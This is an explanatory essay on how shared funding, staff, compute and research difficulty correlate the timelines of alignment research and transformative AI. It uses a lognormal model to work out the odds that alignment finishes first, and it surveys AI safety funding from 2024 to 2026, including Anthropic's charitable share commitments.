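# Common causes behind the speed of alignment research and the pace of AI capabilities

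## Two timelines and the ways they can be linked

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. People pursue both at once, often in the same companies and on the same kinds of hardware. Many alignment researchers hope for usable results before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is uncertain when either will happen. The same money, people and computing power influence both dates, so the dates may move together, and anyone who estimates them separately can misjudge the odds that the alignment results will come first.

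Suppose that in December 2026 a funder is considering an alignment program that its researchers expect to take 12 years, until the end of 2038. By July 2026 the online forecasting platform Metaculus had collected predictions from about 1,900 people on when a developer will first announce a general AI system, a milestone often used as a proxy for transformative AI. The median was November 2030, and the range ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The program would finish about two years after the end of that range, so the funder would probably turn it down.

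This common shortcut fixes the program's length at 12 years and uses a forecast of when AI will arrive to find the probability that it arrives after year 12. Most funders know the forecast is shaky. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The 12-year figure gets less scrutiny, though it depends on assumptions about budgets, staff and hardware. If general AI arrives in 2030, one likely reason is that the field kept attracting money and talent, and some of both may have reached the program. If it still hasn't arrived by 2045, investors may have lost interest long before, and the program may have lost half its staff. The shortcut uses the same 12 years in both cases.

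Waiting to see which future comes about also has a downside. The research organization Forethought points out in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that some work useful on long timelines loses value if delayed.

*The Plan* (2021) compared the two timelines for a real research program. In it, the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out to resolve basic confusions about what an agent is and then build AI that learns human values. His median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 10 to 15 years, a gut estimate based on how much the previous decade had surprised him. He expected his own field to have a workable paradigm in about five years, based on a rough look at its rate of progress, and gave his plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". He also said another AI winter, a long slump in AI funding and interest, would not shock him. A winter would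 have given him more time, but it might also have shrunk the pool of donors and colleagues his plan relied on.

Forecasters can predict directly which will come first, instead of estimating each timeline separately. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an older essay, reports that the site's community was not hopeful that anyone would solve the problem of controlling AI before the first general system. Such a forecast includes the effect of any link the forecasters believed in, but readers can't tell from it what that link was.

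### Work divided by speed

Let T, the arrival time, be the number of years from now until transformative AI arrives. Let A, the completion time, be the number of years until an alignment program yields usable results. The program finishes in time if A is smaller than T. Because the results must be usable, A includes the time needed to turn whatever understanding exists into something that can be put together in practice, for which Wentworth allowed 18 to 24 months.

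Each time equals the amount of research still needed, divided by the speed of the research:

$$A = \frac{D_A}{S_A} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{D_T}{S_T}$$

D is the difficulty of the goal, meaning the work remaining, and S is the speed at which people do that work. If the funder's program needs 240 researcher-years and employs 20 researchers, it takes 12 years. With 40 researchers it would take six if the work divided perfectly, which it seldom does. If the speed changes from year to year, S is the average over the whole period.

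Some forecasters already build T this way. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project first estimated how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) a milestone in automated coding requires. That requirement serves as the difficulty, and the growth of effective compute as the speed.

A driver is an input that sets the speed of research, such as money, people or computing power. Drivers overlap, since money buys both of the others. When one driver feeds both kinds of research, it ties $S_A$ to $S_T$. Difficulty offers another route: if the facts that make AI hard to build also make it hard to align, $D_A$ and $D_T$ are large together or small together. Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions and shows how the pieces combine. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and for the two times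 it splits into four terms:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ln A, \ln T) = \mathrm{Cov}(\ln S_A, \ln S_T) + \mathrm{Cov}(\ln D_A, \ln D_T) - \mathrm{Cov}(\ln S_A, \ln D_T) - \mathrm{Cov}(\ln D_A, \ln S_T)$$

The first term on the right is the contribution of shared drivers, and the second is that of shared difficulty. The two subtracted terms pair the speed of one field with the difficulty of the other. For example, if AI turns out harder to build than investors hoped, disappointed donors may also cut alignment budgets. $S_A$ is then low when $D_T$ is high, so their covariance is negative, and subtracting it strengthens the link between A and T.

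Funders can also observe speed more easily than difficulty. They can see budgets and headcounts every year, but the amount of work remaining becomes clear only near the end, and estimates of it can be badly wrong until then.

The effect of a common cause depends heavily on how it acts on each field. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* whether economic growth was bad for AI safety. Growth speeds up both fields, he reasoned, but AI work splits more easily among many people and gains more from computing power, while safety work depends on insights that build on one another. He therefore preferred worlds where the deadline fell in 2055 to worlds where it fell in 2035. A reader replied that if a slowdown left the proportions of work unchanged, it would only delay whichever came first. The formulas support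 this, since a factor that doubles both speeds halves both times and leaves their order unchanged.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI forecasting, argues in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that economic growth without much population growth lets each researcher get more done in a working life. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done in parallel, which favors the field that depends on long chains of insight. The two writers disagree over whether growth mainly puts more people on a problem or makes each person more productive. Knowing that both fields share a driver is therefore not enough to determine which one it helps more.

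### Common causes and screening off

The standard account of common causes comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published in 1956, after his death. Suppose that two events X and Y happen together more often than they would if they were independent, so that P(X and Y) is greater than P(X) × P(Y). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), Reichenbach's principle is that either one event causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. Such a C makes both X and Y more likely. It also accounts for the whole correlation, because X and Y are independent both among the cases where C happened and among the cases where it did not. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" X from Y.

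His own example was a traveling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted one time in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill 17% of the time. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%. A manager who hears that the leading man is ill should raise the chance that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%. If the manager already knows that the food was tainted, her chance is 80% whether or not he is ill, because the food screens off his illness from hers.

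Future investment in AI could play the same role as the food. If it were the only thing connecting A and T, a forecaster who knew the full course of investment would learn nothing more about A from being told T. In practice there are several common causes, and holding one fixed leaves the correlation that the others produce. For example, two futures with identical budgets can still differ in how hard the research proves to be. Correlation can also remain when a common cause is divided into coarse categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a common cause can take many values, sorting them into two groups will not generally screen off its effects from each other. If a forecaster sorts futures into "boom" and "no boom", A and T will still be correlated within each group, since some booms are much larger than others.

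Reichenbach's conditions describe a cause that makes both events more likely. A common cause of two quantities, such as A and T, can also increase one and decrease the other. A law that moved researchers out of capabilities work and into alignment would shorten A and lengthen T.

### Four kinds of link

A common cause is a factor that affects A and T separately, rather than affecting one through the other. In a direct effect, progress in one field influences the other, as when a stronger model gives alignment researchers something new to study. The distinction matters when someone tries to change one of the dates. Suppose a funding boom is speeding up both fields, and a regulator slows capabilities research without reducing the funding. If the boom is the only link, alignment research continues at the same speed. If alignment researchers also depend on the newest models, their work slows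 too.

Statistics alone may not show which link is at work. Suppose capabilities progress and alignment progress are correlated, but the correlation disappears once funding is held fixed. This pattern fits a funding boom that pays for both equally as well as a chain in which impressive AI systems attract money that then speeds up alignment research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three causal structures that imply the same pattern of independence: a common cause, and a chain running in either direction. A forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them, such as which change came first or what happened when an outside event moved only one of the variables.

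AI systems may also do alignment research themselves. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even very incomplete research agendas would then give them useful starting points.

The remaining link is shared ignorance, which can correlate a forecaster's estimates even if no cause acts on both fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation" and defines it as a dependency that arises when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events. For example, an engineer might have little data on two similar safety valves that fail independently of each other. The engineer pools their records and concludes that they share a failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The chance that both fail is then the average of 0.01% (1% × 1%) and 0.81% (9% × 9%), which is 0.41%. Multiplying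 the average rate of 5% by itself would give only 0.25%.

The error grows with the uncertainty. Song and Kim (2023) give formulas for the size of the error in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*. For two components and a lognormal distribution (a skewed bell curve) whose 95th percentile is ten times its median, the correct figure is about seven times what simple multiplication gives.

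Forecasts of A and T can be correlated because the forecaster makes the same mistake in both. Someone who habitually underestimates how long research takes will probably set both dates too early. Someone who judges both fields by the last few years of progress will err in the same direction on each if those years were unusual. A correlation due to the forecaster's ignorance can be hard to distinguish from one due to a shared difficulty, since nobody knows in advance how difficult the research will be. The difficulty is shared if some fact about AI affects how much work both goals require, for example if both depend on the same missing discovery. Better forecasting would not remove that link. If the forecaster has instead misjudged two unrelated problems in the same way, better evidence about each would make the estimates less correlated. The forecaster's odds should reflect the correlation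 in either case, but only a shared difficulty helps a funder predict how the research itself will go.

### Possible worlds and a single history

A forecaster who needs the correlation between A and T needs to know whether the possible futures in which AI comes early also tend to be the ones in which the program finishes early. Whether spending on alignment and spending on capabilities have risen together in the past is a different question. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries. Years with high water therefore tend to be years with expensive bread, though there is no reason to think that the two have a common cause.

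The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the puzzle to how the data arise. Estimating a probability from frequencies usually requires independent draws, like balls from an urn. Successive years are not independent, because a year of high water usually follows another. Two rising series will match for long stretches whatever their causes, so the match is little evidence of whether a higher sea would have come with more expensive bread. The encyclopedia concedes that this objection can also apply where a common cause is plausible. An actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow, so the theatre troupe's records form a time series as well, yet few people would reject tainted food as the explanation for that reason. The restaurant explanation is convincing because everyone understands how bad food makes two people ill.

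Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can use a sample of outcomes to measure how its arrival time correlates with the completion time of alignment research. A forecaster has to estimate the correlation from how much each driver could vary across plausible futures and how strongly alignment and capabilities research would each respond.

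## How correlation changes the odds that alignment research finishes first

*Safety timelines* (2022), by the AI safety group Apart Research, estimated a roughly 59% chance that alignment would be solved before a weak form of general AI arrived. The group drew dates for solving alignment from a bell curve with a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and separately drew dates for the AI's arrival from a Metaculus forecast. This method treats the two dates as independent, and a reader objected that they probably weren't. The group replied that the calculation was only an illustration and that the ways the timelines interact still needed modeling.

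If the two times are linked, the calculation also needs their correlation. Structural engineers face the same problem, since a beam fails if the load on it exceeds its resistance, and the two can vary together. *Bivariate Lognormal Probability Distribution* (1984), a note in the *Journal of Structural Engineering*, sets out the calculation for that case and compares a correlated example with an uncorrelated one. Here the completion time A replaces the load, and the arrival time T replaces the resistance.

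### The model

Research times are lopsided. A program that should take 10 years can run 20 years over, but it can't finish 20 years early. A common way to allow for this is to assume that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, which makes the time itself "lognormal". The model also assumes that ln A and ln T are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two, including their difference, follows a bell curve as well. It needs five numbers:

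- $m_A$ and $m_T$ are the means of ln A and ln T. Each is the logarithm of the median time, so a program with a 12-year median has $m_A = \ln 12$.
- $s_A$ and $s_T$ are the standard deviations of ln A and ln T. They measure uncertainty as a ratio. With a value of 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.2 of the median.
- $r$ is the correlation between ln A and ln T, which is their covariance divided by $s_A s_T$. It runs from −1 to 1, and in this model zero means independence.

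The program finishes in time if ln A − ln T is below zero. That difference follows a bell curve with mean $m_A - m_T$. Its variance is $s_A^2 + s_T^2 - 2 r s_A s_T$, because whatever the two logarithms have in common drops out when one subtracts them. Dividing the distance from the mean to zero by the standard deviation gives

$$P(A < T) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_T - m_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_T^2 - 2 r s_A s_T}}\right)$$

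where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ approaches 0 for large negative z and 1 for large positive z.

The examples below use 0.8 for both standard deviations. For arrival times, this matches a survey described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). If artificial general intelligence comes before 2100, the median expert surveyed gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The first and last of these dates are 13 and 39 years after 2026, a ratio of three. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is ln 3 / 1.35, or about 0.8. For alignment programs, 0.8 is an assumption.

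The working examples use a round median of eight years for AI's arrival, or late 2034. That is much earlier than the expert panel's median but close to that of Metaculus forecasters in February 2026, who gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their median had moved earlier by July, and some forecasters now expect AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of that second milestone arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

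### Odds for early and late programs

If the program from the previous section has a median length of 12 years instead of a fixed length, the numerator is ln 8 − ln 12, or −0.41, at any correlation. If A and T are independent, the denominator is 1.13, and the program succeeds with probability Φ(−0.36), or 36%. At a correlation of 0.5, the denominator falls to 0.80 and the probability to 31%. At 0.8, the denominator is 0.51 and the probability is 21%.

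| Program's median | AI's median | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 years | 36% | 31% | 21% |
| 30 years | 8 years | 12% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 8 years | 12 years | 64% | 69% | 79% |

Positive correlation between the two finishing times moves the probability that alignment research finishes first away from 50%. The probability falls if alignment research has the later median finishing time and rises if it has the earlier one. If the medians are equal, the probability is 50% whatever the correlation. Participants in an online discussion of alignment and takeoff speeds reached the same result informally.

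For the 12-year program, the ratio A/T has a median of 12/8, or 1.5, at every value of r, and the program finishes first only if the ratio is below 1. With independent dates, the central two-thirds of the probability covers ratios from about 0.5 to 4.6, so a ratio below 1 is not unusual. It can happen because the program is unusually fast or because AI is slow, and either can happen without the other. With a correlation of 0.8, the same range narrows to between 0.9 and 2.5. When AI is slow, the program is now usually slow too, so it has fewer chances to finish first.

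For long programs, correlation can decide whether a grant makes sense. If the dates are independent, the 12-year program is about three times as likely to finish in time as the 30-year one, and a funder might well back the longer program if it promised a much better result. The 12-year program is six times as likely to finish in time at a correlation of 0.5, and 47 times as likely at 0.8. The 30-year program's 12% chance under independence came almost entirely from futures in which the two timelines did not speed up or slow down together.

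Apart Research's estimate was instead above 50%, at 59%. If its two dates had followed this model with equal spreads, a correlation of 0.5 would have raised the estimate to 62%, and a correlation of 0.8 would have raised it to 69%.

Both effects are larger when AI is forecast to arrive sooner. If the median forecast for AI is two years away, a 12-year program has a 6% chance of finishing first when the two dates are independent and about a 1% chance when their correlation is 0.5. The same change in correlation raises a one-year program's chance from 73% to 81%.

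A negative correlation would push the odds towards one half. At r = −0.5, the 12-year program would have a 38% chance of finishing first. Competition for the same scarce researchers could produce a negative correlation, because hiring them would speed up one field and slow down the other.

### What an early or late arrival implies

The overall probability averages over all the dates on which AI might arrive. A funder may also want to know how the program would fare if AI came early, or if it came late. In the model, learning that AI arrives in t years changes the median completion time to

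$$\text{median of } A \text{ given } T = t \;=\; 12 \left(\frac{t}{8}\right)^{r s_A / s_T}$$

and reduces the standard deviation of ln A from $s_A$ to $s_A\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. With r = 0.5 and equal spreads, the exponent is one half and the standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.69. If AI arrives in four years, half the expected time, the program's median falls from 12 years to 12 × √(1/2), or 8.5. Its chance of finishing within the four years is then Φ((ln 4 − ln 8.5) / 0.69), or 14%. With independent dates the median would have stayed at 12, for a chance of 8%.

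| AI arrives in | Program's median, given that date (r = 0.5) | Success if independent | Success at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 1% | 6% |
| 4 years | 8.5 years | 8% | 14% |
| 8 years | 12 years | 31% | 28% |
| 16 years | 17 years | 64% | 47% |
| 24 years | 21 years | 81% | 58% |

The program is therefore less likely to finish first on timelines longer than about seven years than it would be under independence, and more likely to on shorter ones. If AI takes 24 years, three times the expected time, whatever slowed it has probably slowed the program too, and the program's median completion time rises to 21 years. The losses on long timelines outweigh the gains on short ones, so the program's overall chance of finishing first falls from 36% to 31%.

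The table also shows that the shortcut of fixing the program's length at 12 years gives the wrong odds for particular arrival dates. A funder using it would give the program no chance if AI came in four years and call it certain to succeed if AI took 24, while the model gives 14% and 58%. The shortcut's overall figure, the 31% chance that AI takes longer than 12 years, exactly matches the model's figure at a correlation of 0.5. The shortcut ignores both the uncertainty in the program's length, which would raise the figure, and the correlation, which would lower it, and these errors cancel when the spreads are equal and r = 0.5.

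Some people plan around the futures in which their work could succeed. The forum post *When you plan according to your AI timelines* recommends planning by the median arrival date given that alignment eventually succeeds, which its writer puts at about 30 years away. In the model, the median time until AI arrives is eight years overall. Among the futures in which the 12-year alignment program finishes first, the median is about 14 years if the dates are independent, 12.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 11.3 at 0.8. There is still reason to plan for longer timelines than the overall median, but the adjustment should be smaller when the dates are correlated.

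The same writer adds that if humanity gets 30 years, it will mostly be because people deliberately delayed AI. The table's last column shows what to expect after learning that AI will take a given time, for whatever reason. Suppose instead that governments force a delay, so that AI takes 16 years rather than eight. If common causes are the only link between the dates, alignment research continues at the same speed, and the program's median stays at 12 years. Its chance of finishing within 16 years is then 64%, as in the independent column, compared with 47% when AI takes 16 years without a forced delay. A delay forced by policy therefore helps the program more than an equally long delay caused by an investment slump.

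### Booms that change the medians

So far the medians have stayed fixed while the correlation changed. News of a boom, however, moves the medians. Whether the boom helps the program depends on how strongly each field responds to it.

An elasticity is the percentage change in research speed for a one percent change in a driver. Write $e_A$ for the elasticity of alignment research and $e_T$ for that of capabilities research. If a boom multiplies a driver by k, and the increase lasts for the whole period, alignment research becomes $k^{e_A}$ times as fast and capabilities research $k^{e_T}$ times as fast. Each completion or arrival time shrinks by the same factor as the speed grows, so ln A falls by $e_A \ln k$ and ln T by $e_T \ln k$. Subtracting gives the change in their ratio:

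$$\Delta \ln\left(\frac{A}{T}\right) = (e_T - e_A)\ln k$$

If alignment and capabilities research have equal elasticities, the boom doesn't change the odds that alignment research finishes first, just like the factor in the previous section that doubled both speeds. If capabilities research responds more strongly, the boom lowers those odds, even though the alignment program also finishes sooner.

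Suppose that spending quadruples, and that the elasticity of research speed with respect to spending is 0.5 for capabilities and 0.2 for alignment. Capabilities research doubles in speed, and AI's median falls from eight years to four. Alignment research speeds up by about a third, which cuts the program's median from 12 years to nine. The ratio A/T rises from 1.5 to about 2.3. With the same spreads as before, the program's chance of finishing first falls from 36% to 23% if the dates are otherwise independent, and from 31% to 15% at a correlation of 0.5. If spending instead fell to a quarter, both medians would be about 16 years, and the program would have an even chance of finishing first.

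Economists' models assume, rather than estimate, elasticities of roughly this size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Gan sets the elasticity of capabilities research with respect to computing power at 0.5, so quadrupling the computing power doubles the pace of that research. For safety, Gan assumes half of the usual rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. Quadrupling that share doubles the second half and makes learning 1.5 times as fast overall, an elasticity of about 0.3.

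But safety learning in Gan's equations depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. If a boom quadrupled a lab's computing power and the lab divided it as before, capabilities research would go twice as fast and safety research no faster. The elasticity of alignment research with respect to the boom would be zero. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to know whether the boom multiplies the lab's total resources or the part that reaches alignment researchers.

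Other drivers may have different elasticities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 0.75 for economy-wide technological progress with respect to the number of researchers. If capabilities research had that elasticity while alignment stayed at 0.2, quadrupling the number of researchers would raise A/T by a factor of 2.1 instead of 1.5.

### How much correlation one driver can produce

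The median dates should account for a boom that everyone knows about. A boom that may or may not happen widens the spread of both dates and increases the correlation between them. The elasticities limit how large that correlation can be.

Let v be the standard deviation of the logarithm of a shared driver, such as future spending on AI, and suppose that everything else affecting A is independent of everything else affecting T. The covariance between ln A and ln T is then $e_A e_T v^2$, and the correlation is

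$$r = \frac{e_A e_T v^2}{s_A s_T}$$

Suppose one standard deviation of uncertainty about spending is a factor of three in either direction. With elasticities of 0.5 and 0.2, the correlation is only about 0.19. If both elasticities were 0.5, it would be 0.47.

More uncertainty about spending raises the correlation only up to a point, because spending can explain at most all of the uncertainty about when AI arrives. With equal spreads, the highest possible correlation is the smaller elasticity divided by the larger, or 0.4 in this example. Adding more shared drivers with the same elasticities doesn't raise this maximum. A forecaster who believes that alignment research responds weakly to money, people and computing power, and that the correlation is 0.5 or higher, must be assuming another link, such as a shared difficulty.

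Someone who says that the two fields "depend on the same money" may mean that A and T are correlated, or that more money wouldn't change which finishes first. With elasticities of 0.5 and 0.2, only the first claim is true, because the dates are positively correlated but more money makes the program less likely to finish first.

### Where the model could mislead

The lognormal distribution is used here for convenience. With a median of eight years and a standard deviation of 0.8, it leaves less than a 1% chance that AI arrives after 2100. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would still not agree by 2100 that general AI exists. An alignment program may also never succeed, however long it runs. A simple correction is to multiply its chance of finishing first by the chance that its approach can work at all. If the chance that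 the approach can work is one half and is independent of timing, the 12-year program's 31% becomes about 15%.

Joint normality also assumes that a single correlation describes the link between the two fields on both short and long timelines, but the real link may vary. Ordinary fluctuations in AI budgets might barely affect alignment research, while a collapse of the industry might delay both fields by a decade. The correlation would then be weak in most futures and strong in the slow ones, and the model would overstate the program's chances of finishing first on long timelines.

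The spreads matter about as much as the correlation. Halving both standard deviations has the same effect on the overall odds as raising r from 0 to 0.75, since both halve the denominator. Wider spreads have the opposite effect. The Metaculus figures from February 2026 imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 for ln T, which gives the 12-year program chances of 39%, 35% and 29% at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Forecasters can also be overconfident. Lifland and colleagues now believe AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

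Constant elasticities are an approximation too, and a poor one for large changes. In one variant of the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because experiments that must be done in sequence eventually become the bottleneck. The elasticity starts at 0.75 and falls to about 0.37 once the number of researchers has quadrupled. A hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress about 4.5 times as fast, compared with 32 times if the elasticity stayed constant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related objection to standard models of research. Forecasters need to know how quickly the supply of research effort will grow and how quickly people will get better at using large amounts of it at once.

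An elasticity measured on research speed in one year can overstate how far a lasting change in the driver would move the final date. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research share slows down by a factor of 1.4 at any given moment. An 18-month stretch of development then takes 22 months, rather than the 25 that this factor alone would imply, because the lab's computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

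Nobody has good measurements of alignment research to put into the formula. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that no one has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The elasticity of 0.2 is a guess at how that protection responds to funding.

The correlation is also a guess, but it matters more for some programs than for others. A program with a 10-year median, against eight years for AI, has a 42% chance of success at r = 0 and a 39% chance at r = 0.5. That difference is smaller than most funders' uncertainty about the medians. For the 30-year program, the same change in r cuts the chance of success by more than half.

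## Investment booms that also pay for safety research

Money is the easiest shared cause to trace, because companies and charities publish some of their figures. When investors pay more for a stake in AI, most of the new money goes to building and selling AI, but some funds AI safety. AI safety includes alignment research, security, testing AI systems, policy work and training for newcomers. Most funding figures combine several of these, so they overstate what alignment programs receive.

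### Four routes from investors to safety researchers

Investment booms reach safety research most directly through AI companies' own budgets. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. If a company gives its safety teams a constant share of its spending, their budget doubles whenever the company's does. Companies also support outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million, over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest.

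Gifts of company stock take longer. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees can give to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts until the donor recommends where to send them. Anthropic adds its own shares to its employees' gifts. Shareholders bear the cost, but the gifts don't use up cash that could have bought computing power. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company told prospective investors about a large non-cash expense for the gifts.

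Some foundations own AI stock outright. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, adds that it approved $1 billion in grants over the last eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million of it.

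Investors can also buy into safety firms directly. Halcyon Futures, which starts new organizations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more. Manifund reports that the 30 or so organizations it has helped launch have since raised $500 million. A boom probably makes this fundraising easier, but a firm that has to earn a return will favor safety work that customers will pay for.

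### Safety funding from 2024 to 2026

The biggest safety funder outside the companies is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

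Manifund also lists the other funders. Many of the figures are its best guesses from public information, and the staff numbers include only people working on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
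| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | 6 |

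The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so funding roughly tripled. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants. The totals also leave out spending on research inside AI companies, which may be larger than all the grants combined.

Counts differ even for a single funder in a single year. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 covers a set of activities, while its public database sorts grants by fund and shows $324 million from the fund devoted to transformative AI. Manifund reaches the $409 million in the table by adding $85 million from a second fund, which covers several global catastrophic risks. The database also lags. By November 2026 it showed $287 million from the two funds for that year, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August, and it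 omitted the Resolution grant.

A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, so the $1 billion will also pay for research in 2027 and 2028. Annual spending would be a better measure for estimating research speed, but few funders publish it.

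AI companies' fundraising has grown about as fast as Coefficient Giving's safety commitments, from a far higher base. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that generative AI application companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, double the total for all of 2025. The 2025 total was therefore about $109 billion, or roughly $310 for every dollar that Coefficient Giving committed to safety. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market in November. Together, these sums come to $299 billion, about 2.7 times the 2025 total, while Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by a factor of at least 2.8. Any other fundraising in the second half of the year would make the companies' growth higher.

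The similar growth rates are weak evidence for an elasticity of about one, because two rising series can match for unrelated reasons, as Venetian sea levels and British bread prices did. Most of Coefficient Giving's grant money since its founding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, so its grants did not grow simply because AI stocks rose. Its stated reasons for spending more on safety are its growing alarm at AI progress and an expected wave of new philanthropy, which it wants organizations to be large enough to use well. To that extent, the boom is already raising safety budgets before most of the new donors have given anything.

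### Anthropic's charitable shares

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The stock closed its first day of trading at $97.17 and was at $87.64 two trading days later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces how these swings affected the company's charitable commitments, starting from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

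Anthropic made the largest commitment by contributing 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns. About half of the staff have also pledged shares. Anthropic matches their pledges at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch valued the pledges at about $23 billion and the matches at $53 billion, based on a price of $95 a share.

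| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employee pledges and matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $80 billion | $76 billion | $156 billion |
| $87.64 | $74 billion | $70 billion | $144 billion |
| $83 | $70 billion | $66 billion | $136 billion |

The charitable commitments amount to a fixed number of shares, about 1.64 billion, so their value changes in proportion to the share price. When the price fell by 7.7%, from $95 to $87.64, their value fell by 7.7% too.

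The elasticity could be higher when the share price rises. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the $83 offering price. If the share price rose 50%, to $124.50, and the board added the shares, the fund would hold 7% of the company instead of 5%. The fund's value would more than double, from $70 billion to about $148 billion, for an elasticity of 1.8.

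Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. TechCrunch's total excludes these pledges. The company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients.

### How much will go to safety

Nobody has said what share of this wealth will pay for AI safety. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed who would oversee it or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic gave large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular populations as possible uses, and named help for workers who lose out to AI as one example. Since the company already does safety research itself, the fund might be meant for other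 causes.

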